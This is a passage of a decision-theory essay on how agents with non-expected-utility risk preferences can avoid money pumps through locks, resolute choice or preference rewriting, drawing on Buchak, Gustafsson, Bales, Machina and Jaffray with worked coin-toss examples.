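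An agent can also pay for commitment by turning money down. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak discusses such a case, which the philosopher Briggs raised against her theory. In a version with a coin toss, the agent can either fix its decision before the toss or receive $10 to wait until afterwards. If it waits, it will take A after heads, so waiting is worth 160. Fixing "B on heads" now is worth 168.75, so the agent refuses the $10. Taking the $10, waiting and still picking B after heads would have been worth 178.75.

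Buchak replies that this better course may never have been open to the agent. On one view of agency, an agent's present self cannot choose for its later self. It can only influence that self as it would another person, by setting up penalties, removing options or encouraging a desire to honour past wishes. The standard view is that two people who each do the best they can given what the other will do are not irrational, even if both end up worse off than they might have been. Any loss from committing would then be a misfortune, like having an unreliable business partner. On a different view, the agent acts as one person over time and should simply carry out the best plan, so it needs no precommitment. Buchak does not choose between these views. She grants that it is irrational to choose something worse in every state than an available option, so she and Briggs disagree about what counts as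 available. Gustafsson settles this for his own examples by stipulating that the agent could intentionally follow any plan in the decision tree.

### How strong the lock has to be

After heads, the agent values A at $25 more than B, so any lock, such as the escrow deposit, holds only if breaking it would cost more than $25. The agent would pay at most $18.75 to set up the lock, because it decides before the toss, when the $300 on tails is still possible.

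A lock that the agent will break is worse than no lock. Suppose breaking it costs $10. The agent predicts that after heads it will pay the $10 and take A, leaving $90. Before the toss, it values $300 on tails and $90 on heads at 90 + ¼·210 = 142.5, compared with 150 without a lock, and it has also paid the setup cost. A sophisticated agent will therefore not buy a lock that it expects to break.

The $25 figure assumes that nobody helps the later agent, but the dealer may want the swap too. The dealer gives up $100 and gets back B, which pays $150 on average. A dealer who cares only about averages gains $50 and could spend almost all of that on breaking the lock. Together, the agent and the dealer have $75 to gain, so if they can cooperate, the lock must cost more than $75 to break. That cost must also grow with the stakes. If the prizes were a thousand times larger, the agent alone would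 pay up to $25,000 to get out.

Often the agent won't know how strong its lock is. Suppose the lock holds with probability q, and otherwise fails and leaves the agent free to swap at no cost. Before the toss, the agent then has a 1 − q/4 chance of getting at least $100 and a ½ + q/4 chance of getting $300. Its position is worth

100·(1 − q/4)² + 200·(½ + q/4)² = 150 + 18.75·q²

So the lock adds $18.75 if it is certain to hold, $15.19 if it holds nine times out of ten, and $4.69 if it holds half the time. This agent would pay only a quarter as much for a lock that is half as reliable, so an agent that dislikes risk in this way has a particular reason to want proof that its lock will work.

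### Can a high price bring the money pump back?

Gustafsson thinks that binding does nothing to defend the agent's preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he compares it to Odysseus's choice between sailing past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied. The original decision tree had no option to bind oneself, so an agent that uses one has not escaped the original money pump. If we add the option to the tree, it may not be free, and if it costs enough, choosing it would be irrational. The agent would then be vulnerable to the money pump again. Gustafsson makes the same argument about an agent that escapes by revising its preferences.

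In the coin example, the argument works even if commitment costs very little. If the dealer charges $10 and commitment costs $10.01, the agent still pays the dealer. Because the dealer sets the fee, the argument holds for any commitment cost c above zero, provided the dealer knows c and is willing to charge less. The dealer's takings shrink along with c, though, and if the agent can bind itself for a cent, the pump brings in less than a cent per tree. If c is zero, the argument fails, because the agent would rather bind itself for free than pay a fee.

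Whether it matters that someone can extract a fraction of a cent depends on what the argument is meant to establish. Gustafsson wants to show that certain preferences are irrational, so he needs only one possible situation, however unlikely, in which they expose the agent to a money pump. He holds that there is no such thing as rational luck, so an agent's preferences can't be rational merely because it happens never to meet a dealer. He says explicitly that he is defending money-pump arguments, not money pumps as a practical way to make money. Experiments have found that people don't let others pump them indefinitely, but he doesn't see this as a problem for his argument, because people who change their preferences to stop the losses seem to have learned its lesson.

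For an agent choosing between binding and rewriting, the actual price matters, and the argument does not favour rewriting here either. If rewriting its preferences cost $12, the agent would again pay the dealer $10. Only an agent that had conforming preferences from the start would avoid both costs. The argument is therefore more relevant to which preferences a designer should give a new agent than to which remedy an existing agent should buy.

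Some philosophers think that a loss suffered only by agents who can't bind themselves doesn't count against how those agents choose. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne used this principle in 2004 to defend standard decision theory, which can lead agents to disaster in some problems with infinitely many decisions. The same defence could apply to the agent in the coin example, since it loses money only because it can't bind itself for free. Meacham argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) that the principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject it. Schwarz is somewhat sympathetic to the related conclusion that an ideally rational agent must be able to bind itself.

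Gustafsson denies that expected utility maximisers are exploitable in infinite problems. In one of his examples, an exploiter offers the agent a little more money at every trade, but takes it all back, plus an extra payment, if the agent never stops trading. An agent with foresight will not accept every offer, so it avoids the payment. It still passes up money wherever it stops, but Gustafsson counts only exploitation, not missed gains, as a sign of irrationality.

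It is not obvious how a setup cost fits into this distinction. The agent is paying for what it could have kept, which Gustafsson considers irrational whatever form the payment takes. But if the money goes on computing time, nobody has exploited the agent, and Gustafsson treats exploitation as a separate worry partly because the exploiter gets something for nothing.

In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou questions whether a rational agent needs to penalise or remove alternatives if it can resolve to follow a course and then follow through. For such an agent, c is zero. Andreou's cases concern cooperation and self-control, where an agent that gives in to temptation loses a larger benefit. It is less clear whether the same resolve is rational for an agent that prefers A after heads and has nothing further to gain from keeping B.

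### One commitment for many trees

An agent that expects to meet many dealers can buy one commitment that covers every tree. Suppose it can pay $1,000 once to bind itself to carry out, in each tree, the plan that was best at the start. If dealers would otherwise charge $10 per tree, the commitment breaks even after 100 trees. Over 10,000 trees, it costs 10 cents per tree. The agent ends up with "B on heads" in every tree whether it binds itself or pays the dealers. The two options therefore differ only in the amount it is certain to pay, so the comparison does not depend on how it weighs risks.

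A general commitment may also be partly self-enforcing. If breaking it once destroys it for good, an agent that breaks it after heads gains $25 but then has to pay dealers $10 in each later tree. With three more trees to come, the agent would lose more than it gained. This works only if the agent never knows which tree is the last. If it knows, it will break the commitment in that tree, because it has no future savings to protect. It then has nothing to protect in the tree before that, and the same reasoning applies back to the first tree. An agent that could suspend the commitment for one tree and restore it afterwards would also have no reason to keep it.

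A general commitment only partly answers Gustafsson. Once it is in place, the agent never faces the second choice that the pump needs, and Gustafsson acknowledges that the possibility of his money pumps is a substantial assumption. But he can start the tree earlier, when the agent decides whether to buy the commitment. An agent that expects only 50 trees would rather lose $500 to dealers than pay $1,000 for the commitment. Developers could install the commitment at no charge to the agent, but on Gustafsson's view that wouldn't help, because he objects to the preferences, and another agent could have the same preferences without the commitment. An agent with a long future and a cheap commitment would lose almost no money, though Gustafsson could still call its preferences irrational.

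### What rewriting costs by the old agent's standards

An expected utility maximiser that replaces the original agent must rank A and B the same way whether or not a coin toss comes first. The original agent prefers A when the choice stands alone and B when a coin toss comes first, so a successor that strictly prefers either option will choose against the original agent's preference in one of the two cases.

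| Agent | Loss when offered A or B alone | Loss in the coin tree |
|---|---|---|
| Successor that prefers B | 25 | 0 |
| Successor that prefers A | 0 | 18.75 |
| Original, bound at cost c | 0 | c |
| Original, bound for free | 0 | 0 |

These are losses as the original agent values them, which in the coin tree means before the toss. An expected utility maximiser prefers B if its utility equals dollars, and A if its utility is the square root of dollars. In either case, it will not pay the dealer for a lock, because it does not expect to abandon its plan.

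Free binding is never worse than rewriting on this measure, but costly binding can be. Suppose the original agent expects ten offers of A or B alone and ten coin trees, and simply adds up the losses. Rewriting in favour of B would cost it $250, and rewriting in favour of A would cost $187.50. A $2 lock in each coin tree would cost only $20. Now suppose it expects one offer of A or B alone and 100 coin trees. The locks would cost $200, but a successor that prefers B would cost only $25, plus whatever the rewriting itself costs. When the choices that rewriting would spoil are rare, and the agent must buy a lock every time, rewriting can be cheaper even by the standards of the agent it replaces. (An agent that treated all these decisions as one large lottery would arrive at different totals.)

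The original agent decides whether to rewrite, and it has only its own preferences to decide with, so it judges the successor's choices by those preferences even though the successor doesn't share them. The successor prefers B and thinks it gains $50 whenever it takes B over A, and on average it does end up $50 richer. If the decision instead belongs to a developer who thinks the original preferences were a mistake, the losses measured by those preferences don't matter.

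The successor may also spend money on things the original never wanted. Bales (2023) makes this point in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* about an AI system with circular preferences that trains a successor without them. To break the circle, the successor must lack one of the original's preferences, so it may pay to exchange one outcome for another that the original liked less.

The same thing happens in the coin example. If the successor that prefers B already holds A, it will pay up to $50 to exchange A for B. The original values A at 100, and B after a $50 payment at only 25, so the loss can approach $75, three times the figure in the table. The square-root successor will pay up to $25 after heads to exchange B for A. At that price, the original's valuation before the toss falls from 168.75 to 131.25, a loss of $37.50. As Bales notes, such arguments assume that the original cares about outcomes,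 whoever brings them about. An agent that cares only about its own actions might not mind what its successor pays for.

### How much is protection worth?

Precommitment and rewriting are both wasted effort if the agent would rarely lose anything without them. Bales examines a common argument that advanced AI systems will act like expected utility maximisers because others could exploit them if they did not. In early versions of the argument, AI systems modify their own code to become unexploitable. Bales doubts that we should expect this, and focuses on whether developers and competition would push systems in that direction. That pressure might be weak, because immunity to exploitation has limited benefits and real drawbacks.

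A dealer can exploit an agent only if the dealer knows the agent's preferences, wants to take advantage of them and is in a position to do so. For instance, only someone with access to a rare mineral can exploit an agent's preferences about it. Company boards seem to get by without immunity to exploitation. If one director ranks three proposals X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X by majority vote, so in principle someone could exploit it. Yet many boards still decide by majority vote, despite fierce competition between companies. Bales calls this kind of evidence suggestive rather than decisive. A board can also refuse to reopen a vote, which is itself a form of commitment.

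Software may be easier to exploit than a board, because an adversary who obtained an AI system's source code could perhaps read off its preferences. Bales raises this possibility but does not pursue it.

In the coin example, anyone who offers the agent A after heads will lead it away from its best plan, even if they mean no harm and charge no fee. Bales accepts that ordinary events can do this, but thinks they justify protection only against sequences that are likely to arise. We can calculate how much that protection is worth in the coin example. Suppose someone offers the swap after heads with probability s. Without a lock, the agent's position is worth 150 + 18.75·(1 − s)², by the same calculation as for a lock that might fail. A reliable lock raises this to 168.75.

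| Chance of a swap offer after heads | Most the agent would pay for a lock |
|---|---|
| 100% | $18.75 |
| 50% | $14.06 |
| 10% | $3.56 |
| 1% | $0.37 |

The agent would pay $3.56 to remove a 10% chance of a swap, which is nearly twice a tenth of the full price. It would pay extra for the last bit of certainty for the same reason it discounts an unreliable lock so heavily. Even so, when the chance of a swap is only 1%, a lock has to be very cheap to be worth buying.

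Immunity to money pumps also doesn't protect an agent from most of the ways people take advantage of one another. An expected utility maximiser can still believe a fraudster's lies, give in to a threat or lose money to an investor who knows the market better. Bales therefore counts the effort of making a system's preferences conform as an opportunity cost, because developers could have spent it on, say, improving the system's reasoning about finance, which might protect it from more losses. Computing what an expected utility maximiser would do also takes resources. The opportunity cost would disappear if developers had enough resources to do everything. But building and testing locks has an opportunity cost too, so this point counts against both remedies.

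Bales concludes that the costs of full immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits. A more likely outcome is a system that approximates an expected utility maximiser, most closely where exploitation is a serious risk. In the coin example, such a system might compute ordinary expected utility in decision trees where someone could offer a swap, and use r(p) = p² everywhere else. It would keep B after heads and take A when offered a choice between A and B on their own, just as the original agent would with a lock.

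## Does a bound agent still have its old risk preferences?

Such a system would make the same choices as the original agent with a lock, even though part of it computes ordinary expected utility. An agent's choices in a few decision trees therefore aren't enough to determine its preferences. In the coin example, "the old risk preferences" might mean the function r(p) = p², or the agent's preference for A over B once the coin has landed heads. That preference depends on both r and the agent's practice of applying r only to what can still happen.

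An agent that deletes its key keeps both r and its preference for swapping after heads, and ends up with B only because it can't swap. An agent that reads the history keeps r but applies it to the whole tree, so it ranks B first after heads. An agent that switches to r(p) = p loses both its old r and the preference for swapping. Philosophers disagree about which of these a resolute agent resembles, and so about whether it has protected its preferences or replaced them.

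### McClennen's case and Machina's

McClennen defends resolute choice by its benefits to the agent. In *Connections*, a chapter of his 1990 book, he calls it a pragmatically defensible answer to the problem of dynamic consistency for agents who can't accept expected utility theory. Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* explains that, on McClennen's view, the earlier self adopts a rule that then shapes the agent's preferences, and the later self has an incentive to comply when both selves do better that way. Piper adds in the chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* that the agent should be able to defend the plan both when making it and when carrying it out.

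In the coin example, this depends on the dealer. If the dealer charges $10, a sophisticated agent pays it and after heads holds B minus $10, which is worth 65. A resolute agent holds B after heads, which is worth 75. The resolute agent was also better off before the toss, by 168.75 to 158.75, so being resolute benefits it both before the toss and after heads.

Suppose the dealer charges $25, or there is no dealer. The sophisticated agent keeps its ticket, swaps after heads, and ends up with A, worth 100. The resolute agent has 75. Its later self would have done better without the plan, though its earlier self gained from it. McClennen's two-sided defence therefore works here only when someone is selling protection for less than $18.75.

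*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes an agent that doesn't need to persuade its later self to keep to a plan. Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin then reminds his mother that she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If she considered only what could still happen, she would have to agree, both now and after every later toss. A sensible mother would refuse because Benjamin has already had his chance.

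On this view, the mother's preferences haven't changed. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* describes Machina as deriving later preferences from earlier ones by conditioning on any risk the agent has already borne. The agent therefore always chooses what it planned. Machina's agent never prefers A after heads, so it has no temptation to resist.

The mother is an easier case than the coin agent, though, because she plausibly cares about fairness. A critic could say that "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a better outcome than "Abigail gets the treat". The coin agent cares only about dollars. It has to keep B because of $300 it did not win, and fairness is not involved.

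### Six ways to be resolute

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice stops looking plausible once someone spells out how it works. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six versions of it, and each has a rough counterpart in code.

| Version | The agent after heads | A program that works this way |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | Prefers A, keeps B anyway | Scores A higher but carries out the stored plan |
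| Revision | Has come to prefer B | Has replaced r, or has added a bonus to B's score |
| Constraint | Prefers A but cannot take it | Has deleted its key or handed over to an executor |
| Second-order | Prefers A, but a preference for steadfastness wins | Has a supervisor that overrules the scoring step |
| Fine-grained | Prefers "B, keeping the plan" to "A, breaking it" | Scores each option together with its history |
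| Conservative | Keeps to the plan unless it prefers not to | Uses the plan to break ties |

The conservative version doesn't help in the coin example because there is no tie to break. It would help if A paid exactly $75. Both options would then be worth 75 after heads, but before the toss "B on heads" would still be worth more, 168.75 to 131.25. Gustafsson applies this version to agents with incomplete preferences, who sometimes rank neither option above the other. Even for them, he sees nothing irrational in dropping the plan once the reasons for adopting it no longer apply.

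He argues against the counter-preferential version that an agent's preferences should already include everything it cares about, so if it prefers A all things considered, choosing B is irrational. He considers a reply much like McClennen's, that the plan has left the agent better off than it would have been without one, with 75 instead of 65 in the coin example. But once the coin lands heads, the agent can no longer end up with 65. Its alternative is now A, which is worth 100, so following the plan no longer serves the agent's ends.

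This objection is just as strong against software. A programmer can easily write a program that scores A at 100 and then outputs B, and Gustafsson would call its choice irrational. He gives no reason to think that the program would malfunction or abandon its plan. Although the program ignores its scores here, it is hard to dismiss them as idle, and so not really preferences, if the same scoring step makes it take A whenever the choice between A and B comes up on its own.

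Gustafsson thinks the second-order version isn't really separate. If a preference for steadfastness affects what the agent does, it belongs in the agent's overall preferences, and the axioms of expected utility theory apply to those. The same applies to a program with a supervisor. If the supervisor reliably overrules the scoring step, the program as a whole ranks B first, so we again have an agent that cares about its history.

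Gustafsson replies that the fine-grained agent has no good reason to care whether it keeps its plan, because once the coin has landed heads, having adopted the plan earlier is no reason to stick to it. He treats two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could care which one it gets, and he thinks a rational agent could not care about keeping a plan for its own sake. He accepts that this restricts what an agent may rationally want, which a purely formal decision theory would not do.

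Machina's rule resembles the fine-grained version, but an agent that follows it cares only about dollars, not about sticking to plans. The agent would keep B even if it had never made a plan. Gustafsson's remark about past decisions therefore doesn't apply to the rule, but his sunk-cost objection does, because the agent still lets a lost $300 affect its choice between A and B.

### What changes when the agent is a program

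One of Gustafsson's two objections to the constraint version is that people who adopt a plan can still depart from it, even if they never do. He points out that planning feels this way from the inside. A person can't make A unavailable just by deciding not to take it. But a program that has deleted the only copy of its key can't swap, so this objection fails for a good lock. It still applies to a weak one, such as a setting the program can change back.

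His other objection, which doesn't depend on psychology, is that the original tree gave the agent no chance to bind itself. Deleting a key, leaving a deposit or installing an executor adds a move at the start of the tree, so an agent that does any of these has solved a different problem.

Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, rejects a similar complaint about resolute people. His paper concerns cyclic preferences, but this argument applies more widely. Critics say that if an agent can choose a whole course of action at the start and then follow it, the decision tree should show that choice as a separate opening move. Rabinowicz replies that a resolute agent, unlike a robot, can stay on course or deviate at every step, so its plan is not a single move.

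An executor, however, is more or less a robot. Once the agent has handed over its plan, it makes no further decisions, so it can't use Rabinowicz's reply. Good locks answer the objection about ability but make the objection about the extra move harder to avoid. A program that was already reading the history before it met the dealer avoids both objections. It adds no move to the tree, and after heads it is free to swap but doesn't want to. If it installed the rule just for this tree, though, installing it was also an extra move.

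Gustafsson thinks the revision version proves his point, because if an agent can escape exploitation only by adopting different preferences, the original ones still look irrational. He calls the defeat of money pumps in this case a victory for money-pump arguments. The clearest example of such a revision is replacing r everywhere. A smaller one would add a bonus of more than 25 to B's score in this one tree and remove it afterwards. The program would keep its usual attitude to risk everywhere else, but it would still need a new preference to get past the dealer.

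### An exchange with Thornley

*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, raises the same worries. It argues that independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding exploitation, because an agent can keep to its plans instead. It recommends giving up expected utility theory altogether, and cites Scott Garrabrant's view that the theory wrongly makes agents stop caring about possibilities they have ruled out.

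The philosopher Elliott Thornley made four criticisms in the comments. One concerned the essay's claim that sophisticated agents were also immune to money pumps. Thornley pointed out that they aren't on the usual definition of a money pump. The author agreed and added a correction, after which the argument relied mostly on resolute choice.

Thornley's central criticism, taken from Gustafsson, was that a resolute agent either acts against its own preferences when the time comes, which seems irrational, or changes them, which does nothing to defend the original ones. Another criticism was that Quiggin's theory and a similar one from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman were meant to describe how people choose, so they don't show that independence is too strict a standard of rationality. A third was that the Allais choices don't violate independence if disappointment counts as part of the outcome.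 The author gave the familiar reply that redescribing outcomes in this way would make independence impossible to violate.

The author's answer to the dilemma was that some agents have preferences about the whole course of events from the start. Such an agent doesn't change its preferences along the way or act against them. It only seems to do so if we assume that its "real" preferences at each point are only about what is still to come.

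This describes Machina's agent well, since it compares 168.75 with 150 both before the toss and after heads. That agent escapes the dilemma because it never preferred A after heads, so its escape doesn't show that an agent which did have that preference could keep it. If a program used to score only what remained and now scores the whole tree, Thornley could fairly count that change as a modification. The two sides are then back to disagreeing about separability.

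The essay's example comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters, in which agents maximise the long-run growth of their wealth. Other commenters doubted that the example helps. When each bet multiplies an agent's wealth, the best long-run strategy is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. This is expected utility with a logarithmic utility function, so it satisfies independence, and any such agent keeps to its plans without effort. The author replied that the agent becomes risk-neutral when bets add to its wealth instead of multiplying it, so the rest of the package can reverse its ranking of two gambles. One commenter answered that a logarithmic function is almost a straight line for bets that are small compared with total wealth, so a logarithmic agent and a risk-neutral one would often choose alike anyway. The coin agent is a better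 test case because it clearly violates independence as long as only dollars count.

Thornley's dilemma also doesn't cover locks. An agent that has deleted its key still prefers A after heads, but it has no choice to make, so it doesn't choose B over A. A critic can then only object that the lock was an extra move.

### Is the better plan available?

The dispute between Briggs and Buchak is about what an agent without a lock can do. In Briggs's example, Rhoda has the same r(p) = p² as the coin agent and prefers one Allais lottery, L1, to another, L2. Someone offers her useful information along with a small bonus, but she knows that she will choose L2 once she has the information. So she turns down the offer and ends up with L1, although she could have had L1 plus the bonus. In the earlier coin version, the agent refused $10 to postpone its decision until after the toss.

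Buchak reports Briggs as arguing that the better course was available to Rhoda because she could have performed every step in it. On this view, a strategy can be available even if the agent can't choose all of it at any single time. Buchak replies that this conflicts with sophisticated choice, which tells an agent to treat its later choices as fixed. If they are fixed, the agent's options are only what it can do now.

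She makes the point by treating Rhoda as two players, and we can do the same with the coin agent. The early player either takes the $10 and waits, or refuses it and immediately commits to "B on heads". If the early player waits and the coin lands heads, the late player chooses between A and B. In each cell below, the first number is the early player's value before the toss, and the second the late player's value after heads.

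| | Late player would keep B | Late player would take A |
|---|---|---|
| Early player takes $10 and waits | 178.75, 85 | 160, 110 |
| Early player fixes B now | 168.75, 75 | 168.75, 75 |

The late player would take A, because 110 is more than 85. The early player expects this and fixes B, since 168.75 is more than 160. Both would have done better if the early player had waited and the late player had kept B. But neither made a mistake given what the other would do, and Buchak thinks the same may be true of a single agent at two different times.

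Rabinowicz uses a married couple to argue that exploitability doesn't prove irrationality. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y. They start with x, and a dealer charges a fee for each trade. The wife trades x for y, her husband trades y for z, and the wife trades z for x. The couple now has x again and has paid three fees, yet neither spouse has cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz thinks that coordinating would be good for the couple but that rationality doesn't require it of either spouse. Likewise, he thinks resoluteness is desirable for a single agent over time but not rationally required.

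Briggs and Buchak disagree about whether an action that an agent could perform, but won't, counts as one of its options. Reading a program's code doesn't settle this, because the code shows what the program will do after heads but not whether such an action is an option. This is so even though a program that reruns its scoring step after every event looks like Buchak's series of separate players, and one that computes a plan once and then follows it looks like a single agent.

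Rabinowicz's own proposal, which he calls wise choice, is easier to apply. An agent should consider only the plans that it expects to carry out if it adopts them, and choose the best of them. For a program, which plans are usable depends on its locks and its scoring rule. The coin agent can't count "keep the ticket, then keep B" as a usable plan until it has a way to stick to it.

Briggs doesn't dispute that resolute agents avoid the loss. Briggs and Buchak agree that anyone who accepts sophisticated choice, and thinks it irrational to end up worse off in this way, must reject risk-weighted expected utility. Supporters of Buchak's theory can therefore either deny that the loss is irrational or adopt resolute choice. Buchak thinks resolute choice may be the better option if an agent's successive selves are more unified than separate people are.

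### A recent money pump that leaves plans aside

*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) extends the argument to agents who dislike unknown odds. The result covers many theories, so it matters whether it also covers agents that keep to a plan.

Suppose an agent would rather bet $100 on a fair coin landing heads than on drawing a red ball from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls. It would also rather bet on tails than on black. Before it bets, someone offers to tell it whether the coin and the ball "match" (heads with red, or tails with black).

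1. If they match, a bet on heads pays exactly what a bet on red pays, and a bet on tails pays what a bet on black pays. The agent should be indifferent within each pair.
2. If they don't match, heads pays what black pays, and tails pays what red pays.
3. Suppose that on learning of a mismatch the agent finds red at least as good as heads. Then it finds red at least as good as heads whichever answer it hears, although it preferred heads before asking.
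4. Suppose instead that it prefers heads to red after a mismatch. By step 2, it must then prefer black to tails. So it finds black at least as good as tails whichever answer it hears, although it preferred tails before asking.

Either way, the agent knows that hearing the answer will undo one of its present preferences. Elga and Gustafsson build a tree in which the agent pays a small amount to avoid hearing the answer, even though it could have listened and kept its original bet for free. As in the coin example, paying ends the sequence, so they don't need to assume anything about how the agent would behave after a mistake.

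They do assume that the agent is sophisticated, and an appendix adapts the tree for naive and myopic agents. They mention resolute choice only in two notes, which cite earlier work by its defenders and critics, including Gustafsson's book. The proof also relies on a principle they call Learning Elimination. Under this principle, once an agent has learned something, its preferences depend only on what each option would pay in the cases that remain possible. In their example of a lottery with 500 numbers, if you learn that the winning number is either 5 or 18, you can compare two tickets without looking at what they pay on the other 498.

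Machina's agent would reject that principle, because what it could have won on the other numbers may still affect its choice. An agent that has deleted its key can accept the principle, but the decision tree doesn't include its lock as a move. Elga and Gustafsson therefore extend the threat of money pumps to another large class of preferences, but they add no new argument against agents that bind themselves.

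### Would an artificial agent have to give up its preferences?

Gustafsson's conclusion is about which preferences are rational, so he needs only one possible money pump to support it. Bales examined a different claim, the prediction that advanced AI systems that start out with other preferences will come to maximise expected utility. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

A defender of binding might concede that an agent which needs a lock to avoid a loss has shown that something was wrong with its preferences. The defender could still argue that the lock weakens the prediction that the agent will rewrite those preferences, because it could stop the losses without changing what it wants.

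The concession is larger than necessary. Gustafsson claims that his argument succeeds against agents that escape exploitation by changing their preferences, but an agent that deletes a key hasn't changed any. His case against this agent is that it would still pay the dealer in a decision tree where it couldn't delete the key. That is a reason to think its preferences are irrational only if paying in that tree is a sign of irrationality and one such tree is enough. Rabinowicz accepts that foresight won't save an agent with cyclic preferences from exploitation, but denies that this alone makes the preferences irrational.

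The second half of the reply is stronger. Fear of exploitation supports the prediction only if changing its preferences is the agent's best protection, and a software lock that takes few resources would also protect it. The prediction could still be true, because locks may take a lot of resources, developers may want a system that is simple to analyse, and there may be reasons to maximise expected utility that are unrelated to exploitation.

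Bermúdez (2010) helps explain why the two questions are easier to separate for software than for people. He argues that resolute choice seems right from one perspective but can guide action only from another. The plan looks best before the toss, but the person has to act after it. A program can use a lock to settle the later action before the toss. It will then carry out that action after heads, though whether the action is justified at that point remains open.

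### Does a bound agent look like an expected utility maximiser?

The prediction could also be about behaviour, in which case an agent might fulfil it without changing its preferences. Within a single decision tree, the bound coin agent looks like an expected utility maximiser. It refuses the dealer's $10 offer and keeps B after heads, as an agent with r(p) = p and utility equal to dollars would.

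This is true of any tree that the agent enters with a free lock and r(p) = p². Let G(t) be the probability that its chosen plan pays more than t dollars, and H(t) the same for a rival plan. If no plan can pay less than nothing, the chosen plan is worth ∫G(t)²dt and the rival is worth ∫H(t)²dt. The chosen plan is best, so

∫H² dt ≤ ∫G² dt

A square is never negative, so (H − G)² ≥ 0, which means that H² ≥ 2GH − G². Putting the two together gives

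∫G·H dt ≤ ∫G² dt

The left-hand side is the rival's expected utility, and the right-hand side the chosen plan's, under a utility function w whose slope at t dollars is G(t). So the agent's plan maximises expected utility for at least one utility function. (The same argument works for any smooth convex r, with r′(G(t)) as the slope.)

But w depends on the plan. "B on heads" has a ¾ chance of paying more than any amount from $0 up to $300, so w is a straight line over that range. When the agent chooses between A and B alone, it takes A, which pays $100 for certain, so w rises up to $100 and is flat after that. With the first w, the agent would have taken B when offered the two alone, and with the second, it would have chosen "A on heads" before the toss.

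No other utility function fits both choices. If u($0) = 0 and u($300) = 1, keeping B in the coin tree requires u($100) to be at most ½, and taking A alone requires it to be at least ½. At exactly ½ the agent would be indifferent both times. An observer could rule that out by checking whether the agent would pay a dollar to get its choice. An observer can also find the conflict using coin trees alone, because the agent keeps B when tails pays $300 and takes A when tails pays nothing.

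An observer who sees only one tree therefore can't tell whether an agent has bound itself or rewritten its preferences. The observer can detect rewriting by offering the agent a standalone choice between A and B. To tell a locked agent from one that reads the history, the observer would have to remove the lock after heads, for example by giving the agent a new key.

| Agent | After heads | A or B alone | After heads, with any lock removed |
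|---|---|---|---|
| Locked by a key, deposit or executor | B | A | A |
| Reads the history | B | A | B |
| Edited to r(p) = p | B | B | B |

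## Can the best plan be computed?

Every binding method described so far assumes the agent knows which plan to bind itself to. In the coin example, finding that plan takes one comparison, 168.75 against 150. A larger tree can contain far too many plans to compare one by one, even if the agent knows the whole tree in advance. Expected utility maximisers have a shortcut that an agent that violates independence generally can't use.

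### Why working backwards fails

The shortcut is backward induction, which sophisticated agents use to predict their later choices. Under expected utility, it also finds the best plan. In the coin example, a plan's expected utility before the toss is half the utility of the $300 paid on tails plus half the expected utility on heads. Raising the expected utility on heads therefore raises the plan's expected utility, so the agent can choose what to do on heads without considering tails.

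With r(p) = p², however, replacing B with A improves the heads part of the plan but makes the whole plan worse, so a resolute agent that worked backwards would bind itself to the wrong plan.

Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017) point out in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility* that the problem affects any rule that can produce the Allais choices. Under such a rule, the best plan can contain a step that isn't best on its own, as in Raiffa's urn example.

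Without backward induction, the obvious method is to score every plan. If a tree has 30 two-way choice points, each on its own chance branch, a plan has to cover all of them, so there are 2³⁰ (1,073,741,824) plans. Backward induction would need 30 comparisons. Trees with other shapes can have fewer plans. For example, if each choice is between stopping and going on to the next choice, 30 choice points allow only 31 plans.

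Gilbert and Spanjaard's test trees lie in between, alternating two-way choices with two-way chance events. A tree with three rounds has 21 choice points and 128 plans. A tree with ten rounds has 349,525 choice points and 2¹⁰²³ plans, a 308-digit number.

### Jaffray's cooperating selves

One response is to aim for less than the best plan. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, treats the agent at each choice point as a separate self with its own view of the remaining options, and asks how much these selves must cooperate to avoid a dominated plan. A plan is dominated if another feasible plan pays at least as much whatever happens, and more in at least one case. For example, keeping both the ticket and B dominates paying the dealer $10 and ending up with B.

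Jaffray kept backward induction usable by giving every possible course of events a positive weight and looking for the plan with the highest weighted average payoff. Backward induction can find this plan because the quantity being maximized is an ordinary average. The plan can't be dominated, because any plan that dominated it would have a higher average. Repeating this with other weights produces a set of undominated plans.

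His first procedure, *justifiable choice*, asks each self only to avoid options that no undominated plan uses.

1. Build the stock of undominated plans.
2. Delete every option that none of them uses.
3. Apply sophisticated choice to the remaining tree, using the agent's real preferences.

In the coin tree, the stock contains "keep the ticket, then keep B" and "keep the ticket, then swap". No weights favour paying the dealer, so step 2 deletes that option. In step 3, the agent foresees that it will swap after heads, but it can no longer pay to prevent this, so it keeps the ticket and ends up with "A on heads", worth 150. The dealer earns nothing, but the agent has lost its only protection against its later choice. Before the toss, it would have preferred to pay the $10, a plan it valued at 158.75.

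Jaffray shows that justifiable choice blocks every money pump in his narrow sense, where an agent pays a fee and returns to a position identical to an earlier one. Refusing to pay offers the same opportunities plus the fee, so no undominated plan includes paying. The dealer can get around this by adding something almost worthless to the offer. Suppose that an agent that has paid the $10 may, after the first toss, trade whatever it holds for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. Two plans that begin with paying are now undominated:

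- Pay, keep B on heads, take the long shot on tails.
- Pay, take the long shot on heads, keep the $300 on tails.

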